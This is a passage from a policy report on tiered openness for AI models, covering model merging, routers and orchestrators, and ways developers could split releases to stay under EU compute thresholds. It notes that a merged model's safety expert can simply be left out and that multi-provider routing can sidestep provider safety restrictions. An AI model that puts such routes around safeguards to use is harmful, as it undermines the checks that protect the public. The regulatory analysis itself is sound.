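3. **Mix.** In every layer, they placed the copies' feed-forward blocks side by side. These are the parts of the network they expected to be most specialised. A small selection layer chose two blocks for each token. They averaged the remaining weights and trained the joined model on all the data for another 80 billion tokens.

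The mixture also included the unmodified Llama model as a "generalist" expert, because the specialists had lost much of their general ability. Training on code raised the model's score on one programming test from 12.8 to 31.7 but cut its score on a trivia test from 58.5 to 29.9.

The specialists had to share an architecture and a base, and someone had to have all their training data for the final step. That last condition rules out a hospital and a bank that cannot share their records. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, removed it by changing how each expert learns:

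1. They trained a public model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of general web text.
2. Each data owner received a copy and added a second feed-forward block to every layer. The owner trained only these new blocks, on 50 billion tokens of its own data, while the public model stayed frozen. Every expert thus learned to work alongside the same public model.
3. Each owner also trained a short list of numbers that tells the selection layer which text suits its expert. Joining the experts was then mostly a matter of putting the blocks and lists together.

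The team acted as all the data owners, using seven datasets, including news, academic papers and Reddit posts. The finished model had 37 billion parameters and used 20 billion for each token. It averaged 51.3 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. Light tuning of the selection layer on public data raised the finished model's average to 52.4.

In a smaller version with four experts, the average fell from 46.7 to 38.8 when the experts did not learn alongside the frozen public model. Independent developers could still follow the same recipe without meeting, but they would need to agree on the base model and the procedure.

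Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, extended the idea to the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems. Their method, BAR, starts from a finished 7-billion-parameter chatbot and adds experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. This raised the overall score from 31.3 to 49.1, close to the 50.5 they got by retraining one model on everything. Averaging the weights of heavily trained specialists instead gave a score of only 6.5.

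The BAR experts interfered little with one another. The mathematics score was 57.9 with only the mathematics expert and 56.2 with all four. However, the model gets larger with each added expert and takes more computing resources to run.

Two of these experts matter for tiered openness. The tool-use expert teaches the model to call other software, an important part of acting as an agent. A developer could publish a model without this skill, and someone else could add it later. The safety expert teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone assembling the parts could leave it out. The safety score rose from 74.9 to 94.0 when the team added that expert.

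### Joining models through learned connections

Two models can also work together without sharing weights. *LLM Augmented LLMs* (2024) introduced CALM, a method that connects a general language model, the "anchor", to a specialised one. Both models process the input, and small added layers let the anchor use the specialist's intermediate results. Training adjusts only these layers. The combined system could do tasks that neither model could do alone, including some translation from languages with little available text.

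CALM places fewer restrictions on which models can be combined, since its connecting layers can translate between models of different sizes and designs. But someone has to train those layers on suitable examples, and users have to run both models. Each new specialist model also needs its own connecting layers.

Unrelated language models may be easier to connect than their different designs suggest. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) compared how five independently trained models represent the same texts internally and found strong similarities. Even in the weakest pairing that involved the model with the most unusual design, similarity was at least 35 times the level expected by chance. All five were language models, so this does not show that a chess program and a protein model would have much in common.

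### Where the generality comes from

In nearly all of these successes, the components were derived from a general model or connected to one. CLIP could already recognise many kinds of image, Llama 2 could already write and answer questions, and CALM's anchor was a general language model. Whoever published the base model had therefore released most of the general capability before anyone combined the components.

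The scores for FlexOlmo and BAR illustrate this. All are out of 100, but the projects used different tests, so scores cannot be compared between projects.

| | General base | Joined model |
|---|---|---|
| **FlexOlmo** | | |
| Knowledge of many subjects (MMLU) | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| Varied difficult tasks (BBH) | 35.7 | 46.4 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 48.5 |
| Programming | 1.1 | 17.2 |
| **BAR** | | |
| Knowledge | 28.5 | 28.4 |
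| Reasoning | 29.8 | 30.8 |
| Conversation | 48.9 | 38.7 |
| Mathematics | 23.6 | 56.2 |
| Programming | 11.8 | 49.9 |
| Tool use | 25.3 | 45.6 |

The largest gains were in the experts' own subjects. Broad knowledge changed little, and BAR's conversation score fell. FlexOlmo improved on varied difficult tasks, so combining experts can add some breadth, but it extended a public model that was already broad and had been trained on 20 times as many tokens as any single expert.

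A regulator using a generality test should therefore worry mainly about the base model. If the rules kept every general base model in the closed tier, people would lack the starting point these methods depend on. But many strong general models are already public, so someone who wants broad capability can download one.

Under a hazard test, joining components could still matter even when the base is open. A base and two experts might each pass, but the joined model could combine skills that are more dangerous together, such as finding software flaws and operating tools. The published results don't show that joining makes a model much better than its specialists in their own fields. BAR scored 56.2 in mathematics, compared with 55.8 for its mathematics expert alone. The risk is more likely to come from the combination of skills, and neither Shi and colleagues nor Morrison and colleagues tested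 whether their joined model could do more harm than its parts.

A specialist trained from a shared base may also be less narrow than its test scores suggest. When Shi and colleagues trained a copy of their public model only on code, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 55.9 to 29.5, where guessing scores about 25. But *Command A* notes that merging a specialist with its original base can recover much of the lost ability while keeping the new skill. If the base is public, anyone can do this, so the specialist's forgetting offers little protection. Evaluators should merge a fine-tuned specialist with its base and test the result before they decide that it is narrow.

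### Specialists with no common base

A cassava-leaf checker and a chess program that two teams trained from scratch would be much harder to combine than specialists built from one base model. If their architectures differ, their weights don't correspond, so they can't be added together. Even if the architectures are identical, different neurons may do the same job in each network. For example, one network's first neuron might respond to wheels and its second to leaves, while the other network has the reverse. Averaging them would produce two neurons that each respond weakly to both. Specialists from one base mostly avoid this problem because, as *Model Merging* (2026) explains, the original training has partly fixed the arrangement of the neurons.

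Before merging two networks, researchers can try to rearrange one to match the other. They usually measure success by the "loss barrier", which is how much the error rises as the weights move in a straight line from one model to the other. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, adjusted both models at once, using rotations and rescaling as well as reordering. The barrier almost vanished for language models with 160 million parameters and was small for models with billions.

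This is impressive progress, but the models Li and Shen joined were already general and had similar abilities. A low barrier shows that two such models can be averaged without damage, but leaves open whether two specialists can pool different skills. *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem* (2024) came closer to testing this by merging specialists fine-tuned from different general models, and found that reordering the neurons was not enough.

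*Merging Decision Transformers* (2023) notes that robot control had no widely available general model to serve as a shared starting point for specialist models. It proposed starting the robot controllers from a language model's weights, which still meant relying on a general model.

The best evidence on truly narrow components comes from very small image networks. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) merged a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing, and also merged networks that had each learned five of ten kinds of photograph. The merged networks' outputs roughly matched the pooled answers of the two originals, so specialists can sometimes share one set of weights without a general base model.

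The merged model was still narrow. In the photograph experiment, it had only five outputs, too few to give each of the ten kinds its own answer. Sorting two sets of pictures is also very different from writing, planning or programming, and adding more such classifiers would not obviously produce those skills.

Language models specialized by domain offer a more promising route to breadth. In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) began with a phase of shared training, then trained separate models on different kinds of text, such as legal documents and scientific papers. They compared averaging the models' weights with ensembling, which combines the models' next-token predictions. Averaging depended on the shared phase, while ensembling worked about equally well across a wide range of lengths and training texts for that phase.

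With 64 specialists, Li and colleagues' system predicted text about as well as a single model trained with 2.5 times as much computing. This is the strongest sign in this section that breadth can come from the parts as well as from a shared base. But each part was a working language model, much closer to general-purpose than a chess program is, and the main experiments used half their computing to train the shared base. Text prediction is also weak evidence about whether the system could carry out a long task.

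None of these experiments built a general-purpose model from models that a strict regulator would call narrow. That may partly be because few people have tried, since anyone who wants a general model can start from one. For now, a ban on open general base models would block the known ways of merging weights into a strong general model, but it would not stop people from running separate specialist models side by side.

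## Combining many narrow models through a router

Running specialist models side by side avoids most of the difficulties of merging their weights into one model. The specialists can differ in size and design, don't have to share a base model, and some of them can run on other companies' servers. They do need either a router, which picks one model to answer each request, or an orchestrator, which breaks a request into steps, assigns the steps to different models and combines the results.

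The main designs date from 2023 and 2024. FrugalGPT tries a cheap model first and moves on to a more expensive one if a scoring model rates the answer poorly. RouteLLM chooses between a strong and a weak model before either has answered, using a router trained on records of which answers people preferred. HuggingGPT had ChatGPT plan a task and call specialised models from the website Hugging Face, for instance to find objects in a photograph or read text aloud. Many of those models were narrow, but the system still relied on a general model, ChatGPT, for the planning.

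### How a router chooses

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, express a router's choice as a formula:

U = (1 − λ)p − λc

Here p is the router's estimate of the chance that a model will answer correctly, and c is the cost of using that model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The user sets λ, also between 0 and 1, to show how much cost matters. The router calculates U for every model and picks the highest. With λ at 0.2, a question about mixing two medicines might produce these invented figures:

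| Model | Chance of success (p) | Cost (c) | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Medical specialist | 0.85 | 0.10 | **0.66** |
| Large general model | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

The router selects the medical specialist because that model is nearly as good as the large model and much cheaper. If cost didn't matter, λ would be 0 and the router would select the large model.

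A router can make this choice without any medical knowledge, as long as it has a record of how each model did on similar questions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Avengers*, built such a record in a simple way:

1. They used an existing language tool to turn each sample question into a list of numbers, so that similar questions got similar lists, and sorted the questions into 64 groups.
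2. They ran every model on the sample questions and noted its score in each group.
3. They matched each new question to the nearest group and sent it to the model with the best score there.
4. That model answered ten times, and the most common answer won.

The system selected ten open models, each with roughly 7 billion parameters, from 22 candidates. On 15 sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, logic, knowledge and emotions, the system averaged 70.54. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a leading closed model at the time, averaged 69.20, and the best of the ten models on its own averaged 60.93.

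The small models had ten tries at each question, while GPT-4.1 apparently had one. When the chosen model answered only once, the system's average on non-coding tasks fell from 66.98 to 59.19. The system also scored far below GPT-4.1 on medical exam questions (73.89 against 88.77), probably because small models store less knowledge.

Most of the ten models were small general chatbots, and the specialists in finance, medicine and coding were fine-tuned versions of general models. None was narrow in the way a cassava-leaf checker is. The finance model, for example, got 92% of the questions right on a school science test, and the router sent it about half of the test's questions.

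### What routers add, and where they stop

Small general models have since improved, which leaves less for a router to add. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 open models of similar size on 15 sets of questions. The best single model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, averaged 68.01. The best router, which used the earlier study's grouping method, averaged 71.94. The gain was about 4 points, compared with nearly 10 in the earlier study, although the models and some of the questions had changed.

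Some specialists had also lost their advantage over general models. Qwen3-8B, a generalist, scored 79.2 on medical exam questions, while a model fine-tuned for medicine scored 68.5. Qwen3-8B also beat the finance specialist on finance questions, 74.5 to 68.7, but the coding specialist still did better on two of three coding tests. Someone who wants broad competence from small open models can therefore get most of it by downloading one good generalist.

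Li and colleagues also tested routers on 13 much larger models, some open and some closed, using ten harder sets of questions. GPT-5 alone averaged 65.96, and the best router averaged 68.58. RouteLLM, choosing only between GPT-5 and a cheaper open model, reached 67.67, but FrugalGPT scored only 59.71 with the same pair. The best routing method could match GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost. These results show that routing can improve on a frontier model, but they provide little evidence about narrow models.

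In principle, a router could have scored much higher, 91.64, by always picking a small model that answered correctly when there was one. Lu and colleagues compared 21 routing methods on five collections of questions and found that even the best versions fell 10.6 to 29.4 points short of this ideal. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average. Training on about 300,000 questions, together with other improvements, added just 1.24 points.

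Lucky guesses explain little of the gap. When Lu and colleagues had each model answer ten times and counted only its majority answer, the ideal score fell only from 82.7 to 81.7. They think the routers mostly learn which models are good overall, and seldom which one will answer a particular question correctly. In Li and colleagues' tests, when at most three of the 20 small models had the right answer, two leading routers picked one of those models only about a quarter of the time.

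Recognising the subject of a question is much easier. Using the best small model for each set of questions would have scored 73.10, barely more than the best router. A router can therefore send mathematics to one model and law to another fairly well. *Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere* (2026) proposes training a single router that works with changing tasks and models, so users would not have to build a new one for each pool of models.

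### Why many short answers are easier than one long task

Imagine 20 specialists, each in a different field. Each one succeeds on 90% of questions in its own field and 20% of questions outside it, and the router picks the right specialist 95% of the time. The chance of a correct answer to one question is:

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.865

This is a useful system for answering separate questions. But if a task has ten steps and each depends on the one before, all ten must succeed:

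0.865¹⁰ ≈ 0.23

The system would finish fewer than one in four such tasks. A perfect router would help less than one might expect, because the specialists also make mistakes. The table adds a third case, in which a checker catches 80% of wrong answers, never rejects a correct one, and allows one retry.

| Dependent steps | Router right 95% of the time | Perfect router | Router right 95% of the time, plus checker |
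|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.5% | 90% | 96% |
| 5 | 48% | 59% | 81% |
| 10 | 23% | 35% | 65% |
| 20 | 5% | 12% | 43% |

The owner could add a specialist in a new field, such as Welsh land law, and the system would answer questions in that field about as reliably as in the old ones, as long as the router could still tell the fields apart. The new specialist would not improve the system's performance on a ten-step engineering task. To finish ten-step tasks 86.5% of the time, the system would need to complete each step correctly about 98.6% of the time.

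The calculation assumes that errors are independent and are never corrected. A real system might recover from a bad step, or it might fail repeatedly for the same reason. The checker is also harder to build than it looks in the table, because it would have to judge answers in all 20 fields.

A model can make each tool call correctly and still fail to complete a task that requires several. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis* (2026), a model rewarded only for getting individual calls right became almost perfect at single calls but lost the ability to coordinate a sequence of them. When rewarded only for the sequence, it called the tools in the right order but with the wrong contents. It needed both rewards to do well.

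### From choosing a model to planning a task

An orchestrator has to plan the steps, assign them, check the work and combine the results. Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to do this. One of their examples is a programming problem about counting certain stretches of a list of numbers:

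1. **Plan.** The Conductor splits the problem into finding an efficient method and writing the program.
2. **Assign.** It gives each part to a different model, with written instructions, and specifies that the second model may see the first one's answer.
3. **Check.** This problem gets no separate check, but for harder ones the Conductor often adds a step in which a model verifies or improves earlier work.
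4. **Combine.** The last model builds on the earlier answers it has seen, and its output becomes the final answer. In an extended version, the Conductor can read that output and make a new plan.

Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor on 960 problems, rewarding it when the final answer was correct. Its workers were all general-purpose models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and several open models. Across seven tests of mathematics, coding, science and general knowledge, the system averaged 77.27, compared with 74.78 for GPT-5 alone. In a more constrained comparison, a version trained with changing pools of workers beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10% using only the open models.

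*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chip company Nvidia, describes Orchestrator-8B, an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator trained by the team. It could search the web, run code, and call coding and mathematics specialists as well as general models, including GPT-5. The baseline was GPT-5 working alone with search and code.

| Test | Orchestrator-8B with its pool | GPT-5 with search and code |
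|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, very hard academic questions | 37.1 | 35.1 |
| FRAMES, questions that require combining facts | 76.3 | 74.0 |
| τ²-Bench, simulated customer service with tools | 80.2 | 77.7 |

Orchestrator-8B also cost less on the first two tests, at about 9 cents a question compared with 30. OpenAI had reported a higher score for GPT-5 on τ²-Bench, 84.2, but Su and colleagues could not reproduce it.

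These experiments provide little evidence about very long tasks. The Conductor's plans have at most five steps and average three. *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes another small coordinator that could plan tool use but not yet carry out those plans. The customer-service test is closer to agent work, since the orchestrator could take up to 50 turns.

### Where the generality sits

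Su and colleagues also changed the planner while keeping the pool fixed, then changed the pool. The table gives the scores on Humanity's Last Exam.

| Model doing the planning | Search and code only | Full pool, including GPT-5 | Different pool, without GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 19.7 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.7 | 30.6 | 12.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 19.8 | 34.6 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5 | 35.1 | 21.2 | 16.4 |
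| Orchestrator-8B | – | 37.1 | 22.0 |

With the full pool, the score ranged from 19.7 to 37.1 depending on which model was the planner. GPT-5, the strongest model, was not the best planner. It scored lower with helpers than without them because it delegated most of the work to GPT-5-mini, a weaker model. Training Qwen3-8B to delegate produced Orchestrator-8B and raised the score by 6.5 points.

Performance also depended on the workers. Qwen3-8B could answer few of these questions with only search and code, but it scored 30.6 with the full pool, largely by calling GPT-5. Orchestrator-8B lost 15 points with a different pool. Much of the system's ability therefore came from a closed frontier model, and a small planner was enough because its best worker could interpret almost any instruction.

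Truly narrow workers offer no such help. A cassava-leaf checker takes a photograph and returns the name of a disease. If a farmer asks whether to replant a field, the planner has to understand the question, request a photograph, notice if it is too blurred, look up the weather and turn the results into advice. The planner therefore has to be general even if every other model in the pool is narrow. HuggingGPT already used a general planner to direct narrow models.

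Other experiments support the view that planning takes broad ability. Nielsen and colleagues trained a smaller Conductor, with 3 billion parameters, which learned to pick the same workers as the larger one, but the larger one scored higher because it wrote better instructions. *OrchBench* (2026) tests plans in a simulation and traces much of the difference between a strong and a weak planner to missed hand-offs, where one model's result never reaches another model that needs it. In *Orchestra-o1* (2026), a system for tasks that mix media such as images and sound, accuracy was 72.8% with GPT-5 in charge and 26.3% with an untrained Qwen3-8B.

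A planner can be narrow if the whole job is narrow. *SceneOrchestra* (2026) reports that a planner trained only to build three-dimensional scenes did so far better than GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were given only examples to follow. Such a planner can make a collection of tools good at one kind of work, but it could not handle an unrelated task such as preparing a tax return.

Nobody in these studies built a general agent from narrow parts and a narrow planner. A generality test would place only the planner in the closed tier. Routers don't need that generality, so people could still use narrow models from the open tier to answer many kinds of separate questions.

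### Whether to regulate the orchestrator

The orchestrator is an attractive target for regulation because it handles the whole task, while each worker receives only a fragment that may not reveal what the user intends. Researchers have found that people can misuse a combination of models even when each one seems safe by itself.

Restricting orchestrators' weights would be difficult, though. Su and colleagues trained theirs on 16 chips, starting from a model that anyone can download. Even without that training, Qwen3-8B was a better planner than GPT-5 in their full pool. A rule that covered every possible orchestrator would have to cover nearly every small general language model, so it would wrongly restrict harmless chatbots, as the generality test does. Simple routers would be even harder to restrict, since one can consist of little more than a table of scores.

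An orchestrator's capabilities, and therefore its danger, also depend on its workers. Evaluators should test a new orchestrator with the strongest available workers, and a risky specialist with the best available orchestrators. They could not test every combination, so they would have to start with the most worrying ones, such as a capable agent operating biological design tools.

Orchestrators that companies offer as a service are easier to regulate. In June 2026 the Japanese company Sakana AI, where the Conductor originated, launched one called Fugu, which customers use as if it were a single model. *fugu blends models task by task* lists Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 among its workers, along with undisclosed open models and copies of Fugu itself. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* reports that the stronger version of Fugu performs about as well as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview,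 neither of which is among its workers. It also quotes a security engineer who says Fugu carried out a full security assessment from one instruction.

Sakana AI advertises "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". If one provider cuts off access, Fugu can send the work to another provider's model. This would protect customers from a sudden shutdown like the one Anthropic's users experienced that month. Switching providers could also weaken a restriction that a provider or government imposed for safety, if the remaining models together had enough of the same skill.

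Rules for whole systems could require the operator of a routing service to identify its users, keep records of whole tasks and stop harmful ones, as providers do under structured access to a single model. The operator can see how requests fit together, even when each one looks harmless to the provider that receives it. These rules would be hard to enforce against someone who runs a downloaded router and downloaded narrow models on a private machine. In that case, the last chance to prevent misuse is before the release of whichever component supplies the missing skill.

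## Splitting releases to stay under a threshold, and rules against it

A regulator who checks components one at a time gives developers a reason to release a powerful model in pieces. Developers can also avoid a threshold by describing a broad model as a tool for one job, ending training just below the limit, or publishing a base model and leaving others to extend it past the limit.

Honest developers also do these things, except for giving a false description. A company might publish a base model in March and a coding add-on in June because the coding data wasn't ready. The releases can look the same whether or not the developer meant to evade a rule, so gaming is mainly a problem of rule design.

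### One model in three releases

Suppose a tiered regime closes every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A company publishes a general base model that took 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. It later publishes an add-on for programming and another for operating software tools, and training each one takes 2 × 10²⁴ operations. All three releases pass if the regulator looks at them separately. But someone who installs both add-ons has a model that took:

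8 × 10²⁴ + 2 × 10²⁴ + 2 × 10²⁴ = 1.2 × 10²⁵

The combined model is 20% over the compute limit. It might be harmless, since compute is only a rough guide to ability, but the company could not have published it in one piece.

### Counting compute over a model's whole life

The EU already has a way to count compute in such cases, although crossing its own 10²⁵ threshold brings extra duties and does not prevent publication. The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with its main training run. It treats any later work by the developer, or by a contractor for the developer, as work on the same model, whether before or after release. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, confirms that this includes fine-tuning for a special purpose.

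The company's total would therefore reach 10²⁵ operations with the first add-on and exceed it with the second. Its duty to notify the Commission could begin before training ended, once it knew that it would exceed the threshold. Whether the threshold is exceeded is less clear if the add-ons are alternatives that nobody can use together, because no working model would then have taken more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

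The Commission also counts the compute used to produce any weights that a developer merges into a model or uses as a starting point. If a developer distils a large private model into a small public one, the Commission counts the operations used to generate the training text, including text the developer threw away. It doesn't count the large model's own training, which can take much more compute. A model like Kimi K2 would use about 6.4 × 10²² operations to generate a trillion tokens, compared with roughly 3 × 10²⁴ for its own training. The Commission also leaves out the operations used to generate the text if the text is publicly accessible, so a developer could lower its total by publishing the data.

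A developer can also report a model as under the threshold when it is actually over, because the Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30%. For example, a company could in good faith report 9.5 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations for a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁵. The company has to document its assumptions, which would help the Commission spot a deliberately low estimate.

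The count restarts with each new main training run. If the company trained two models from scratch with 6 × 10²⁴ operations each and designed them to work together through a router, they would count as two models under the Commission's method, each below the threshold.

### When someone else modifies the model

The European Commission has a separate rule for companies that modify another company's model. Such a company counts as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The Commission's *General FAQ* repeats this threshold and says that most fine-tuning will fall below it.

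A third of the base model's compute in the example is about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The result depends on who trains the add-ons.

| Who trains the add-ons | How the Commission's method applies | Who is responsible for a model above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| The original company | All the work is on one model, with a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ | The original company |
| One other company, as a single modification | It adds 4 × 10²⁴, half the original compute, so it becomes a provider and must include the base model's compute in its total | The other company |
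| Two unrelated companies, one add-on each | Each adds no more than a quarter of the original compute, so neither becomes a provider | Probably nobody |

With two unrelated companies, users can end up with the same weights, but nobody has to notify the Commission or test for systemic risks. The Commission could still argue that one of the add-ons changed the model significantly, because the one-third figure is only indicative, but it would first have to notice what people were combining. If the companies had developed the model as a consortium, its coordinator would usually be the provider, but companies that have never been in contact have no coordinator.

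A series of companies could take a model much further. If each one uses just under a third of the compute behind the version it starts from, the total after n modifications approaches:

C = 8 × 10²⁴ × (4/3)ⁿ

After three modifications, the total is about 1.9 × 10²⁵. The Commission does not explain whether the "original model" in such a chain is the previous version or the first one. Measuring every modification against the first version would limit the total to about 1.6 × 10²⁵.

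The rule becomes much stricter if the original developer keeps its compute secret. When a modifier cannot find out or estimate the figure, and the original model does not pose systemic risk, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². Each add-on in the example uses 60 times that much compute, so both unrelated companies would become providers.

The Commission chose a relative criterion because training on the same data takes more compute on a larger model, and it did not want to discourage people from modifying small ones. The criterion is sensible for deciding who should write documentation but poor for finding dangerous changes. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach their filtered models the missing biology, they used only about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training.

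### What bank deposits can teach

Banking regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Under the US Bank Secrecy Act, banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Someone could try to avoid a report by depositing $6,000 in the morning and $6,000 in the afternoon, so the bank has to add up the cash that one person deposits in a day. Splitting deposits to avoid a report is also a crime, called structuring, even if the money was obtained legally. Banks must also report many suspicious transactions below $10,000.

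Counting all the compute used over a model's life is much like adding up a customer's deposits over a day. The Commission can classify a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, much as banks can file suspicious-activity reports on deposits below the reporting threshold. A regulator could also copy the offence of structuring, which is splitting deposits to avoid a report, and punish developers who split a release to evade the threshold.

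Rules against splitting bank deposits to stay under a reporting threshold would work less well for AI models. The effects of two add-ons don't simply sum like deposits, because the add-ons may improve a model or interfere with each other. Nobody can see which files people combine on their own computers the way a bank sees its customers' deposits. Regulators also can't recall published weights, whereas a court can seize money years later.

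Unrelated developers are again the hardest case. Three strangers who each publish part of a model may be as innocent of evasion as three strangers who each deposit $4,000 in their own accounts. But the deposits stay separate, while anyone can combine the parts of the model.

### Testing families and complete systems

Evaluators could avoid some of these accounting problems by testing related releases together. In the company's case, they would test the base alone, with each add-on, and with both. Each new add-on doubles the number of combinations, so ten add-ons would give 1,024, too many to test in full.

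Rules against splitting would need to define which releases belong to a family. Defining a family as everything from one main training run leaves out separately trained models that a company designed to work together. Defining it as everything one company makes may put a weather model and a chatbot in the same test, and still leaves out add-ons from other companies.

Toh and Jain argue that a safety evaluation of a base model does not carry over to its derivatives, which people can use without anyone testing them first. Evaluators can partly address this by building some likely add-ons before the base model is released, much as OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for dangerous tasks. This is the best available check on a developer who leaves the final steps to others. But evaluators cannot predict every add-on, and they might keep a useful base model closed because of an add-on that nobody would make.

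Testing a complete product is simpler when one company sells it. The European think tank CERRE points out in *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) that many companies combine several models and services in one product, while the AI Act largely assumes a simple chain from model to system to the organisation that uses it. The Act does have some ways to deal with this. The European Commission says that the Act's rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models both apply to agents, and that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in whether the Commission classifies it as posing systemic risk.

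A system test can't help if the complete system exists only on a user's computer. CERRE suggests that cloud services and websites that host many models could be crucial to monitoring risks, though the Act barely considers them. If a hosting site recorded which base model each upload was built on, it could alert evaluators when several add-ons for one model together began to cover a dangerous set of skills. Developers could avoid this by sharing files elsewhere, but fewer people would find them.

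### Checking what a model is for

A developer who falsely calls a broad model narrow is easier to catch, because evaluators can test the model on other tasks. If a supposed transcription tool can also write programs and plan a journey, the label is wrong. Toh and Jain want regulators to audit the declared purpose and the developer's evidence of safety. An auditor could also compare the declared purpose with the training data and what the developer tells customers.

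Even honest declarations of purpose have limits. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be hard to identify, and that other companies may move a system into a riskier field after its release. Under the Act, a company whose modification makes a system high-risk may become its new provider. This rule helps only when a business offers the modified system openly.

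### A game about openness thresholds

Developers will put more effort into avoiding a rule when they have more to lose by following it. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, use game theory to study how developers respond to a threshold. Their threshold is the degree of openness a model needs to count as open source. A developer that stays below it faces a penalty, such as the cost of complying with rules that exempt open models, so it works in the opposite direction from a threshold under tiered openness. The study does not cover splitting releases.

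The game has two players, a "generalist" that has built a general-purpose model and a "specialist" that can improve it for a particular field. A regulator announces the threshold θ and the penalty p before they start.

1. The players bargain over how to divide the revenue.
2. The generalist chooses how open to make the model, from 0 (not released) to 1 (fully open).
3. The specialist decides how much to invest in improving it.

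Opening the model costs the generalist some revenue and some work on documentation and safety. In return, it gains reputation and no longer pays for all the hosting. Qiu and colleagues calculate that the generalist will keep the model closed if:

p < θ[α₀ + (δ − ε − c)α₁]

Here α₀ is the model's initial performance, α₁ is its performance after the specialist's work, δ is the generalist's share of the revenue from a closed model, ε is the generalist's gain in reputation from openness, and c is the cost of hosting. Revenue equals performance, so everything is on one scale.

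In an invented example, a strong model has α₀ = 1 and α₁ = 1.2, with δ = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and c = 0.05. With a threshold of 0.2, the generalist stays closed unless the penalty reaches about 0.28. Raising the threshold to 0.3 raises the necessary penalty to about 0.43. At 0.4, the generalist would lose money by complying, so a large enough penalty would make it withdraw the model.

Qiu and colleagues also give an example with a weak model, where α₀ = 0.1. Without regulation, the generalist keeps it almost fully closed. With a threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of only 0.05, the generalist opens the model to exactly 0.6. The specialist then improves the model's performance to about 0.27, and both players earn more than before. The formula gives a penalty of about 0.2, which is higher than needed because the formula assumes the specialist would improve a closed model just as much.

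The main finding is that a model's starting performance determines whether the penalty or the threshold affects the developer's decision more. The developer of a weak model gives up little by opening it, so a small penalty is enough to persuade them, and the threshold then determines how open the model becomes. The developer of a strong model may pay the penalty instead, and raising the threshold makes that more likely unless the penalty rises too.

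Qiu and colleagues suggest adjusting penalties to factors such as a model's performance. The EU's maximum fine instead depends on the company's size. It is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million, or 15% of turnover, for one with a turnover of €100 million. Even €300 million might not deter a company with a very profitable model.

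The study makes strong assumptions. It models one generalist with no competitors, and both players know all the costs and act rationally. Openness and performance are each a single number, and each further improvement costs the specialist more than the last. The regulator always detects a model below the threshold. Qiu and colleagues also leave out safety risks and treat greater openness as generally good, so the study cannot show where a closed tier should begin. Its most useful lesson for tiered openness is that a developer who complies often meets the threshold exactly. By the same reasoning, many developers would stop just below a capability limit.

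### Separating evasion from ordinary engineering

A rule broad enough to prevent every kind of splitting would also cover a lot of normal work. Suppose 100 hospitals each fine-tune the base model from the earlier example, using 5 × 10²² operations each. The total, including the base model, is 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold, although no hospital has a model that took more than 8.05 × 10²⁴. A regulator should therefore add up only the compute used for one set of weights and for any separate components that a developer designed to work together.

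A split release would look like deliberate evasion if the developer had trained and tested the complete model before dividing it, or had published add-ons within days of each other that were of little use separately. An add-on released a year later using newly collected data would look much more like ordinary development. Internal plans would settle many cases, but a regulator would seldom see them before the release.

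For a single company, the best approach is to add up the compute automatically and reserve extra penalties for proven evasion, so that the regulator can close a model without first proving intent. Unrelated developers need a different approach, because they have no common plan to punish and none of them controls the final combination. For them, the regulator has to rely on testing the base model and any add-on that supplies a dangerous skill, even if the add-on took very little compute.

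According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has so far mainly held technical discussions with companies about compliance, and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions are not enough. This approach suits a well-known company with a plausible reason for releasing a model in stages, but it is little use against an anonymous developer who uploads an add-on and disappears.

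## Why open-source advocates reject a tier of small and narrow models

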